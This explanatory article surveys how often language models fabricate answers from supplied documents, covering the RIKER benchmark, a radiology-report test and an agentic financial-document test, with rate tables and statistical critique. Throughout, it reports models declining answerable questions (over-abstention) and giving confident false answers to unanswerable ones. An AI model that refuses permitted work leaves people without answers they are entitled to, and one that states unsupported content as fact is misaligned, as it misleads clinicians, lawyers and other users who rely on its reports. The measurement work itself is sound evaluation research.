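# Hallucination floors: can strong language models be made to stop fabricating answers from documents they are given?

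## What is a fabricated answer, and what would a floor be?

In document question answering, fabrication means stating as fact something that the supplied documents do not support. It is part of the wider problem of AI "hallucination", and can arise when, for example, a hospital gives a language model a patient's file and asks a question about it. A floor would be a rate below which fabrication does not fall. Whether one exists depends a good deal on what counts as fabrication and on the conditions under which the floor is supposed to hold.

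Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program builds a reply by drawing from those probabilities one token at a time. Temperature sets how random each draw is. At zero the program always takes the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks less likely tokens more often. Context length is the number of tokens the model receives at once. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested lengths of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Many collections are too large to give the model whole, so a common approach is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program picks out passages that look relevant and the model answers from those. If the search misses the right passage, the text the model receives doesn't contain the answer, even though the collection does.

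### True in the world, or supported by the document

A true statement can still be a fabrication if the given document doesn't support it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". The games were in Paris, but the answer the document supports is "Mars", even though it is false.

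The second standard matters because people usually supply documents whose contents differ from common knowledge. The file may be private, newer than the model's training data, or a draft contract with unusual terms. A model that fills in the usual term misinforms the person who asked, even though the sentence reads well.

Not everyone accepts this standard for every task. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) define a hallucination as any part of a summary that the document neither states nor implies, but they argue that such additions are acceptable when they are true and improve the summary. In one of their examples, a news article about a London mayoral election never mentions the year, but the journalist's summary and one system's summary both correctly add "2016". Their results give this argument little support, since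 over 90% of the material without a basis in the source was wrong. Those systems were small by present standards, and additions from a strong model are probably true more often. Whether an addition is acceptable also depends on what the user wants. Someone who wants an informative summary may welcome the year, but someone checking what the file contains cannot trace it to the text.

Papers on hallucination define the same terms differently. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination "extrinsic" when it adds content from outside the document. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for content that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and "intrinsic" for anything the input fails to support. The added "2016" is therefore extrinsic under the first definition and intrinsic under the second.

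Many published "hallucination rates" measure recall from memory, without a document. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking an openly available model for the first author's birthday, to be given only if known. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Scores on such questions are a poor guide to how models behave with documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports separate tests of the two on the same models. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.1% of the memory questions correctly and gave acceptable, fully supported replies to 36.2% of the document tasks. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1%, so the model that did better from memory did worse with documents. The memory questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers deliberately kept only those that five other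 models had all failed.

### False answers, unsupported claims and misreadings

Fabrication takes two forms. One is a false answer, which is a specific answer to a question that the documents cannot answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, introduced SQuAD 2.0, the test that made it standard to measure this error. Paid workers wrote over 50,000 trap questions, designed to have no answer in the Wikipedia paragraphs they were about. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The trap question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty. The paragraph doesn't name it, so "Bald Eagle Protection Act" is a false answer.

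The workers had to make sure that each paragraph contained a phrase of the right type to be mistaken for an answer. Roughly half of all wrong replies to these questions, from people as well as programs, matched that phrase exactly. So a false answer can be a real phrase from the document that does not answer the question.

Unanswerable questions can also arise without anyone planting them. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, used questions that physicians had written from a patient's referral before seeing the radiologist's report. A quarter of them (154 of 614) had no answer in the report. By contrast, some of Roig's trap questions are about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer is clearly fabricated.

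An unsupported claim is a statement that the documents do not back, in a reply or summary that they could otherwise support. One system in the 2020 summarisation study called the candidate Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith", although the name Nigel appears nowhere in the article. Rates for this kind of fabrication depend heavily on whether they count claims or whole replies. Cheng and colleagues use judge models, which are language models that score another model's output, and fail a whole reply if a single informative claim lacks support. If each claim had an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, a reply with 20 claims would fail about 18% of the time.

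Misreading is a different error, in which the document contains the answer but the model reports it wrongly, for example by taking a figure from the neighbouring row of a table. Finding and correctly reporting what the documents contain is called grounding, and Roig scores it on separate questions from those that measure fabrication. A user who checks the source can find the right figure after a misreading, but after a fabricated answer they will be searching for something that does not exist, and may think they just haven't found it yet.

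In summaries, it is harder to separate invented facts from misread ones. Another system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", when the article described Khan as Labour's likely candidate and Boris Johnson as mayor. This is more a garbled fact than an invented one, but a judge that checks only whether the document supports the sentence will mark it the same as "Nigel". Published rates of unsupported claims therefore tend to include some misreadings, while false-answer rates do not, because a properly written trap question has no correct answer to misread.

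### The two rates

Sinha and McDonald describe question answering as two decisions: whether the document contains an answer, and which words give it. The first decision can go wrong in two directions. The model may answer when it should decline, which puts an unsupported statement in front of a clinician, or it may decline when the answer is there, which sends the clinician back to the full text. Declining because the documents do not contain the answer is abstention. Each error has its own rate:

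false-answer rate = unanswerable questions the model answers ÷ all unanswerable questions

over-abstention rate = answerable questions the model declines ÷ all answerable questions

Suppose a test has 200 questions, 50 of them unanswerable. The model answers 5 of those 50 and declines 15 of the other 150.

| | Model answers | Model declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents hold no answer | 5 | 45 | 50 |
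| Documents hold the answer | 135 | 15 | 150 |

The false-answer rate is 5/50, or 10%, and the over-abstention rate is 15/150, also 10%. The share of the model's answers that are fabricated is lower, at 3.6%, because only 5 of the 140 answers it gave were false. That share would fall further in an office where people seldom ask unanswerable questions. If 10 of 200 questions were unanswerable, the same model would give one false answer among 172 answers.

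Measures with similar names can also be calculated differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists the same formula for over-abstention as the one above. But the measure it recommends for false answering also counts wrong answers to answerable questions, presumably on the view that a model should decline any question it would otherwise get wrong. If 10 of the 135 answers in the table were wrong, the model would score 15/60, or 25%, on that measure, even though its false-answer rate is 10%.

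A model that declines every question has a false-answer rate of 0/50 and an over-abstention rate of 150/150. It is useless, but some common scoring methods still reward it. SQuAD 2.0 gives full marks for a correct abstention, and 4,332 of its 8,862 test questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9 out of 100. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested in 2018 scored 66.3.

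Adding the two rates shows whether a model avoids false answers only by declining indiscriminately. A program that ignores the documents and declines at random, with probability *p*, has a false-answer rate of 1 − *p* and an over-abstention rate of *p*. The sum is 1 for any *p*, including *p* = 1, where the program declines every question. The model in the table has a sum of 0.2, which it could reach only by telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

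Less extreme cases are harder to judge. A second model might answer 1 of the 50 unanswerable questions and decline 60 of the 150 answerable ones, for rates of 2% and 40%. The sum of its rates, 0.42, is worse than the first model's, but a law firm worried about invented clauses might still prefer it. A help desk almost certainly would not. Because the choice depends on both rates, a floor on false answers means little without a limit on how many answerable questions a model declines. An example is the lowest false-answer rate among models that decline no more than 10% of answerable questions.

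When a task calls for a longer reply, a model can avoid fabrication by being vague, just as it can by declining every question. Asked for the main reasons that revenue fell in a quarter, it can reply that "the company faced challenges" and pass any check for unsupported claims. Cheng and colleagues have their judge models disqualify such replies and count them as failures. Testers also have to decide in advance how to treat what Wen and colleagues call partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess, since this could count as an abstention or an answer. Sinha and McDonald avoided the problem by making each model set a yes-or-no flag for whether the question was answerable, and they scored the flag.

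### Three senses of "floor"

The word has at least three meanings in this field, and an argument that slides between them goes wrong quickly.

A measured floor is the lowest rate anyone has recorded so far under stated conditions. Roig uses "floor" this way, for the lowest fabrication rate each model reached across the temperature settings and hardware tested. The number describes particular models on a particular test, so a better model can lower it and harder trap questions can raise it.

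A practical floor is the fabrication rate that remains after every available remedy has been applied. Remedies include better training, better instructions to the model, and safeguards, meaning anything outside the model that prevents or catches fabrication or limits its harm. One safeguard is a detector, a program that flags text the source does not support. Another is a gate that Sinha and McDonald tried, which lets a model's answer through only if enough other models also chose to answer the question. The practical floor is the one that matters to someone deploying a system, and it is the hardest to pin down because the available remedies, which can include having a person reread every source document, depend on money and patience.

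A proved floor is a theorem that every model meeting certain assumptions must err at or above some rate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives bounds of this type for models that predict text well, and Kalai and colleagues extend them. Whether these proofs apply to questions about supplied documents is a separate matter. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, so no theorem can cover all models. Theirs excludes that model by requiring a model to match the distribution of ordinary text.

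For the same questions and the same limit on over-abstention, the proved floor cannot be higher than the practical floor, which cannot be higher than the measured one. The gaps may be wide. A measured rate of 7% is compatible with a practical floor well under 1%, and a theorem could rule out a rate of zero while allowing one too small for any user to notice.

A test also cannot show that the floor is zero. The 5 false answers in 50 from the worked example are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%. If the model had declined all 50 trap questions, its true rate could still have been nearly 6%. To show with the same confidence that a model gives false answers to fewer than one trap question in a thousand, a test would need about 3,000 trap questions with no false answers.

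## What did a 35-model test of document question answering find?

Roig, an engineer at the enterprise AI company Kamiwaza, measured the floor around Christmas 2025 by testing 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model, GLM 4.5, gave false answers to 1.19% of trap questions, and the median model to about 25%. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested gave false answers to more than 10% of them. Roig concludes that models fabricate "substantially, and unavoidably".

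In June, *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) reported results for newer models on the same test. One of them had a false-answer rate of 0.3% even at 200,000 tokens, which made "unavoidably" look too strong. The March study is still useful for understanding how false answers vary with the model, the amount of text and the settings, though several of its numbers are less certain than they look.

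### How RIKER works

Most tests of document question answering start from existing documents, and people then write questions and answers about them. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating), which reverses this order.

A program first fills a database with invented facts about leases, sales visits and employees. For each lease, it records the parties, dates, amounts and which optional clauses the lease lacks. It draws names from shared pools, so the agent who closed a lease is also the agent who filed the field report on it. If the program invented each document separately, the same person might manage a different department in each file, and a question about which manager wrote the most evaluations would have no sensible answer.

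The program then turns the database into documents using templates, not a language model, and varies the tone, section order and standard wording. In the 2025 version, the 32,000-token collection held 10 leases, 44 field reports and 56 staff evaluations, and the 200,000-token collection held 637 documents. The model under test receives the whole collection at once, so there is no search step that could miss the right passage.

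Finally, the program writes questions at twelve levels and works out the answers from the database.

| Levels | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Find a fact in one document | The monthly rent, or a lease's length from its start and end dates |
| 5–10 | Combine facts from several documents | The number of leases active in one quarter |
| 11 | Recognise that a person or company is absent | The rent on a lease between two parties who appear nowhere |
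| 12 | Recognise that a detail is absent | The pet deposit on a lease with no pet clause |

Levels 11 and 12 are the trap questions, where the correct reply is "Unknown", "N/A" or something equivalent. The names at level 11 are unused ones from the same pools, so they look as plausible as the real ones.

Another program scores the replies against the database by matching names, extracting numbers and comparing lists regardless of order. Each question specifies the format for the final answer. The same reply therefore always gets the same score, and there is no judge model to introduce errors. A new random seed produces a new collection, so a model cannot have memorised the answers in training.

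Level 11 gives the clearest evidence of invention, because at level 12 a model could produce a false answer by copying a real pet deposit from a different lease, which is closer to a mix-up. Roig reports one combined rate for the two levels, so the published figures do not show how much each contributes.

### Rates by model and context length

Roig ran each model at four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0), with eight runs at each, on up to three kinds of hardware. He tested all 35 models at 32,000 tokens, 26 at 128,000 tokens, and only 11 at 200,000 tokens, because he left out models that did not natively support that last length. The study used 172 billion tokens, but this is a poor guide to its precision because over 99% of them were input. A model has to process the whole document collection again for every question.

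The table gives the lowest false-answer rate that selected models reached at any temperature on any hardware, as a percentage of trap questions.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.37 | 12.43 | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 5.06 | 9.72 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35 | 7.36 | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55 | 7.22 | not tested |
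| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51 | 30.62 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50 | 56.67 | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 78.27 | 85.76 | not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, only seven of the 35 models gave false answers to fewer than 10% of the trap questions, and five of those were between about 5% and 7%. The median was 25.8%, and 20 models were above 25% (Roig reports 17 in the text, but the rates in the table give 20). At 128,000 tokens, five of 26 models stayed below 10%.

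The lowest fabrication rates at the three lengths are 1.19%, 3.19% and 10.25%. The last figure comes from a different model, Qwen3 Next, so these rates don't show how steeply the floor rises as the text gets longer. None of the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens took the 200,000-token test. Qwen3 Next's rate rose by only about three points, from 7.04% at the shortest length.

Most models gave more false answers when the text was longer. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the best-case rate of false answers rose for 19 of the 26 models, and the median change was a rise of about 4 points. Overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points over the same step, so the extra text reduced models' ability to find and combine facts more than it increased false answers. Lewis found the same pattern in the June results, where scores at 200,000 tokens fell by an average of 9.78% on trap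 questions and 25.6% on questions that combine several documents.

A few models got much worse as the collections grew longer. GLM 4.6 gave false answers to 7% of trap questions at 32,000 tokens and about 70% at 200,000, where it still answered 58% of the single-document questions correctly. Tests on short collections alone would not have revealed the problem. The increase appears in both the 2025 and June 2026 results, with false-answer rates reaching 78.6% and 69.5%. In 2025 Roig raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0, but overall accuracy fell from 37% to 27%. Neither of Roig's papers identifies the cause.

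Roig suggests that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may handle long texts better, because Qwen3 Next is one of them. This seems doubtful, since Qwen3 Coder 480B and Qwen3 235B have the same kind of design and their rates rose by 15 and 13 points between the shortest and longest collections.

### How firm is the 1.19%?

In the paper's conclusion, Roig writes that GLM 4.5 "fabricates 1.19% of answers", but the figure is a share of trap questions, which the documents cannot answer. If people asked the model 10,000 questions and 500 were trap questions, it would fabricate about 6 answers at that rate. If the other 9,500 questions each concerned a single document, its grounding score of 97.72% implies that it would get about 217 of them wrong or decline them. In this example, the model at this length would have far more failures on answerable questions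 than fabricated answers to trap questions.

Roig does not state the number of trap questions. The published percentages fit a set of 126 questions, or 1,008 replies over eight runs. On that count, 1.19%, 1.88% and 6.35% are 12, 19 and 64 replies. If this inference is right, the headline figure of 1.19% represents 12 false answers.

If all 1,008 replies are independent, 12 false answers give a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 2.1% for the rate of false answers. But a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again, so eight runs of one question provide less information than eight different questions. In the extreme case, where the model always answers a question the same way, the sample is effectively 126 questions and the interval widens to roughly 0.1% to 5%.

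Roig also picked this figure as the lowest of eight, from runs of GLM 4.5 at four temperatures on each of two kinds of hardware, so some of the low rate is likely to be luck. If the model's true rate were 1.8% in all eight settings, and the replies were independent, the lowest measured rate would still be about 1.2%. At the setting with the best overall accuracy, GLM 4.5's false-answer rate is 1.88% in one of the paper's tables and 1.29% in another. Roig discloses that AI tools drafted most of the text and made all the tables, which people then reviewed.

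The 2025 paper contains a better estimate for GLM 4.5. In its main 32,000-token test, the model gave no false answers, but only about 11 of the 110 questions were traps. Roig then wrote four new sets of 150 trap questions and ran each set eight times at a single temperature. GLM 4.5 gave false answers 2.1% of the time, ranging from 1.2% to 2.7% across the sets. The paper gives the length of this collection as both 128,000 and 32,000 tokens, but its token count fits 32,000. This estimate uses nearly five times as many questions as the 1.19% figure and doesn't rely on picking the best setting, so about 2% is probably closer to the truth.

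For some other models, the rates changed much more between versions of the test. All figures here are percentages of trap questions at 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Roig, 2025, four question sets | Roig, March 2026, best setting | Lewis, June 2026, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.19 | 1.2 |
| GLM 4.6 | 9.7 | 7.04 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17.3 | 6.35 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 19.9 | 7.04 | 6.4 |
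| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.8 | 49.50 | 50.7 |

Software probably explains part of the DeepSeek difference. In the March study, DeepSeek V3.1 had a false-answer rate of 14.38% on AMD hardware at three temperatures, but between 6.35% and 8.43% on Nvidia hardware. Roig suspects the software used to run the model, which was about two months older on the AMD machines. If so, a change of software version can roughly double a model's rate of false answers. Hardware seems to matter little, since the other models Roig ran on both kinds of machine had similar rates on each.

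The suspect 14.4% reappears in Lewis's results, and several other figures for older models match the March ones to the decimal place. The June report probably reuses some of the March data, which makes agreement between the last two columns weak evidence that the rates are stable. The large drop for Qwen3 Next between the first two columns remains unexplained.

### Finding facts and inventing them

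A model that reads documents well can still fail to notice when they lack an answer. Roig compared the two abilities at 32,000 tokens, using each model's best setting for each ability. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were nearly equal on answerable single-document questions, with 91.5% and 90.2% correct. When the documents lacked an answer, GLM 4.5 Air gave a false one 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B did so 49.5% of the time, a difference that a test with only answerable questions would not have shown.

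These grounding scores also help show whether a model was declining everything. Roig does not report an over-abstention rate, but an unnecessary refusal counts as a grounding error, so GLM 4.5 declined at most about 2.3% of the single-document questions.

Models that find more facts tend to invent fewer. The scores listed for all 35 models give a correlation of about −0.7 between grounding and false answers, which is stronger than Roig suggests by calling the two abilities "weakly correlated". The worst models are bad at both. But among models that get 80% to 97% of single-document questions right, the false-answer rate ranges from 3% to 57%, so a buyer choosing among them would need to test for it separately.

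In the June results, Qwen3.6-27B had the best single-document score of any model at 32,000 tokens (99.7%) with its reasoning mode on, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. But it also gave false answers to 28.4% of trap questions in that mode.

### Model family and size

Roig argues that a model's family predicts its false-answer rate better than its size does. For example, Llama 3.1 had a rate of 40% with 8 billion parameters, 49.5% with 70 billion, and 26.5% with 405 billion. Qwen3 Next had a rate of only 7% with 80 billion.

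The evidence from other families is weaker. Roig describes the Qwen models as clustering between 20% and 27%, but the listed rates run from 7% for Qwen3 Next to 57% for Qwen3 4B. The GLM and MiniMax families did well, but Roig tested no small models from either, so family, size or both could explain their results. GLM 4.7's rate of 16% was also much higher than those of the other GLM models.

Lewis provides a cleaner comparison, because the Qwen3.5 family covers a wide range of sizes from one generation. With reasoning mode off, the false-answer rates at 32,000 tokens were:

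| Parameters (billions) | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 27 | 122 | 397 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-answer rate (%) | 75.1 | 44.4 | 18.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Within this family, size matters a lot up to about 9 billion parameters and less after that. Family and generation also matter, since Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters has a lower fabrication rate than Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. Roig's advice to look at the family first still seems reasonable for someone choosing between large models, but it doesn't justify picking a very small model from a good family.

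Roig also infers from these differences that resistance to fabrication comes from specific training. That is plausible, but the study has no data on how developers trained the models.

### Temperature and endless repetition

People who want accurate answers often set the temperature to zero. Roig tested this practice in 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of them and the fewest false answers in 42. In the other 48, one of the three higher temperatures gave the fewest false answers. Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models.

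The count does not support that conclusion, because it compares one setting with the best of three. If temperature made no difference, one of the three higher settings would come out ahead by chance about 68 times in 90, but one did so only 48 times. A higher temperature may help some models and hurt others, but the data give no reason to expect that raising it will reduce false answers. DeepSeek V3.1's rate of false answers at 128,000 tokens rose from 7.71% at temperature zero to 9.79% at 1.0.

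The stronger argument against temperature zero is that, with long inputs, a model can be more likely to get stuck in a loop, repeating itself until it reaches the output limit. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its replies at temperature zero, and the share fell at each higher setting, to 2% at 1.0. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the share fell from 2.59% to 0.05%, a 48-fold difference, although the ratio is imprecise because the second figure is so small. Roig argues that once repetition becomes the most likely continuation, only some randomness can break the loop, but the study did not test this directly.

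Users can see when a reply is stuck in a loop, unlike when it gives a plausible false answer, but the loop still wastes time. Roig estimates that a loop rate of 0.29% would produce about 640 failed queries a month in an organisation with 1,000 users who each ask 10 questions a day. Loops were rare at 32,000 tokens, and in the 2025 tests they arose mainly on questions that combine several documents. Temperature probably makes little practical difference for simple lookups in a short collection.

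### Newer runs of the same test

The March study covers models from late 2025, and its floors were out of date within months. In June, Lewis reported on 91 model configurations at 32,000 tokens and 54 at 200,000. At 200,000 tokens, 18 of the 54 gave false answers to fewer than 10% of trap questions, which no model in the March study had done. Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning on gave false answers to 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.3% of trap questions at the three lengths tested. It also answered 95.4% of single-document questions correctly at 200,000 tokens, so it was not declining every question.

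Reasoning mode greatly changed some models' false-answer rates. When Lewis's team switched it on, the rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super at 32,000 tokens fell from 69.9% to 2.0%, but the rate for Qwen3.6-27B rose from 14.4% to 28.4%. A rate measured in one mode may therefore not predict the same model's rate in the other.

Later runs at 128,000 tokens gave similar results. *Correct work, measured* (Shrout, 2026) lists false-answer rates of 0.4% for Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning, 1.5% for GLM-5.2 and 1.9% for Qwen3.8-27B. The March study had left out proprietary models, and the few in these newer runs ranged from 0.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 (Shrout, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1 on Signal65 PINNACLE*) to 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Older models had not improved, and Llama 3.3 70B was still at 54%.

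None of this work is independent replication. Lewis and Shrout work for Signal65, a technology analysis firm that supplied servers for both of Roig's studies and developed the newer test suite with Kamiwaza. Roig co-wrote the suite's methodology paper, *Measuring Correct Work* (Shrout and Roig, 2026). Signal65's web summary of the June results, *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER*, describes them as commissioned research. Kamiwaza sells enterprise AI, so it has a commercial interest in how companies judge these models, though that interest does not obviously favour high or low fabrication rates. No outside group appears to have published its own RIKER results, although the method would let one generate a new document collection and check the findings.

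All the runs also use tidy English text generated from templates in three office genres. Real files contain scanning errors, contradictions and specialist vocabulary, and they may mention a missing detail indirectly, which would make it harder to tell that the answer is absent. Roig presents RIKER as a necessary but not sufficient test, reasoning that a system that fails on tidy synthetic documents will also fail on real ones. By that reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B's 54% is a strong warning, but Qwen3.5-397B's 0.3% may not carry over to a hospital's records or a law firm's contracts.

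## Do leading commercial models answer questions the document cannot answer?

Leading commercial models sometimes answer questions that the document cannot answer, and how often they do depends heavily on the questions. In an October 2026 test on radiology reports, models from Anthropic and Google answered between 12% and 17% of such questions. In an earlier test on RIKER's invented business documents, Claude Fable 5.1 answered only 0.7%. The two tests used different models, but text length cannot explain the higher rate on radiology reports, because those prompts averaged only about 1,200 tokens, including the report, while the RIKER collection held 128,000.

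### Physicians' questions about radiology reports

Sinha and McDonald, who work at the laboratory company Labcorp, tested 13 models on RadQA, a set of questions about radiology reports from one institution. Physicians wrote the questions before seeing the reports. The test portion has 614 questions about 104 reports. An answer appears in the report's findings or its concluding "impression" for 460 of the questions, and the other 154 have no answer in either.

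An unanswerable question can closely resemble what the document says. One from the training portion of the dataset asks about gallbladder stones, while the report describes a stone in the bile duct of a patient who no longer has a gallbladder. A model that replies with the line about the bile duct stone gives a false answer.

Each model was instructed to copy out the shortest passage that answers the question, or to mark the question as unanswerable. A false answer in this test is therefore normally a real passage that doesn't answer the question. It is less dangerous than an invented finding only if the clinician opens the report and sees that the passage doesn't answer the question.

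The table gives results for nine of the 13 models, using prompts without worked examples. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is the one SQuAD 2.0 made standard.

| Model | Overall score | False-answer rate, % (95% interval) | Over-abstention rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.717 | 11.7 (6.2–18.2) | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.748 | 12.3 (6.4–19.5) | 10.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.681 | 13.0 (7.1–20.0) | 15.0 |
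| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.738 | 15.6 (8.7–23.8) | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.714 | 16.2 (9.3–24.5) | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.701 | 16.9 (10.1–24.7) | 9.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.710 | 22.7 (14.5–32.1) | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.676 | 26.0 (17.7–35.3) | 13.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.672 | 26.0 (17.8–34.9) | 10.0 |

The intervals are wide because 154 questions is a small sample. Claude Opus 5 gave 25 false answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So could the differences among all the Anthropic and Google models in the study, so the results give no reason to prefer one of them for its false-answer rate. Newer models did no better. Claude Sonnet 5 came out nine months after Sonnet 4.5 and gave eight more false answers, a difference also within the range of chance.

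The over-abstention rates differ more clearly. Sinha and McDonald give no intervals for them, but if the 460 answerable questions were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 4–8% for Opus 5, 6–11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10–16% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 5 declined 26 questions that the report did answer, and Sonnet 4.5 declined 59. Opus 5's two rates sum to 0.22, the lowest of all 13 models, so its low over-abstention rate doesn't come only from answering everything.

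The lowest hallucination rate measured on this test is 11.7%. Among models that decline no more than a tenth of the answerable questions, the lowest is 12.3%, from Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster model than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 5 gave 459 answers on this mix of questions, and about one in 18 was a false answer to an unanswerable question.

Some of these "false" answers may be right. Sinha and McDonald relied on the physicians' original labels, which they acknowledge are imperfect, and no radiologist reviewed the models' answers. In the gallbladder example, a physician could reasonably argue that the report does answer the question, because a patient without a gallbladder has no gallbladder stones. The rates also come from one institution's reports, and Sinha and McDonald didn't check whether any of the models had seen the dataset in training. The only OpenAI models they tested were the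 open-weight GPT-OSS 120B and 20B, not its commercial ones.

### Why models with similar overall scores differ twofold in false answers

Eleven of the 13 models had overall scores between 0.669 and 0.738, yet their false-answer rates ranged from 11.7% to 26.0%. A model earns a full point for each correct abstention and up to a point for each answerable question, depending on how many words its passage shares with the reference answer. The overall score is the average over all 614 questions, so a model can make up for false answers by attempting more of the answerable questions.

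Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick show how this works. The counts below follow from their published rates.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions attempted, of 460 | 401 | 432 |
| Points from answerable questions | 304 | 317 |
| Points from correct abstentions, of 154 | 136 | 119 |
| Total points, of 614 | 440 | 436 |
| False answers | 18 | 35 |

Maverick attempted 31 more answerable questions and gained about 13 points from them, but it also gave 17 more false answers and lost 17 points. The two effects nearly cancel, so the models' overall scores are 0.717 and 0.710. A hospital that compared only these scores would not see that one model gives almost twice as many false answers as the other.

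The twofold gap is between Sonnet 4.5 and a few open-weight models. Only Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.2 had false-answer rates higher than Sonnet 4.5's by more than chance would explain.

Sinha and McDonald found no association, within each model, between how well it extracted answers from a report and whether it gave false answers about the same report. An association would be plausible, since a model that understands a report should notice what it lacks. Their test had only about four answerable questions per report, so it could have missed a modest effect. Across the 35 models in Roig's study, those that read better also gave fewer false answers, but that group included some models that read very poorly.

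A study of long patient histories agrees with the radiology results. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models 1,000 questions about hospital records, and 286 of the questions assumed something the record did not support. Models that did well on the answerable questions did not necessarily abstain on the others.

### Searching a folder of financial documents

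A radiology report fits on a page or two, but in many offices the model must first find the right documents among many others, and it can make errors in searching as well as in reading. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) measured how this affects six companies' flagship models.

Sánchez, of the company Toryx, built an artificial "data room" of credit memos, committee minutes, fund mandates and similar papers, and wrote 41 questions that each require the model to link two to five facts. For example, to determine whether a fund could hold convertible bonds on a particular date, the model has to find the version of the mandate in force that day and then the right clause. The models worked as agents, so they could search and open files themselves. Each model attempted every question three times with only the relevant files in the folder and three times with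 the full folder.

If a model used up its search allowance, the test program required it to answer. Sánchez reports these forced answers separately from unforced wrong answers. Percentages in the table are shares of all replies.

| Model | Freely wrong, relevant files (%) | Freely wrong, full folder (%) | All wrong, full folder (%) | Cost per correct answer, relevant files / full folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
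| Claude Fable 5 | 10.6 | 5.7 | 22.1 | $0.12 / $0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.1 | 9.8 | 21.1 | $0.06 / $0.37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.8 | 19.5 | 19.5 | $0.11 / $0.59 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 17.1 | 25.2 | 26.0 | $0.40 / $0.61 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 13.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 | $0.17 / $0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.8 | 32.5 | 32.5 | $0.18 / $1.20 |

With the relevant files, the models freely gave wrong answers in 9.8% to 17.1% of replies. With the full folder, the range was 5.7% to 32.5%. The low end of that second range is misleading because wrong answers don't count as freely given when a model has run out of its search allowance, which happened to Claude Fable 5 in 55% of replies and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20%. When all wrong answers count, all six models did worse with the full folder, including these two, which appear to improve when only freely given wrong answers count.

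The extra searching was also expensive. With the full folder, models made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many searches and other tool calls as they did with only the relevant files. For five of the six models, each correct answer cost about five to seven times as much. Muse Spark's cost per correct answer rose only 1.6-fold, but it started much higher. The full-folder runs cost about $400 in total, compared with $105 for the runs with only the relevant files.

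None of these figures is a false-answer rate. Sánchez wrote the questions to have answers in the files, so the errors include failed searches, misread clauses and wrongly combined facts, as well as any fabrication. The design can't separate these causes. Models got no credit for abstaining, and none declined a question.

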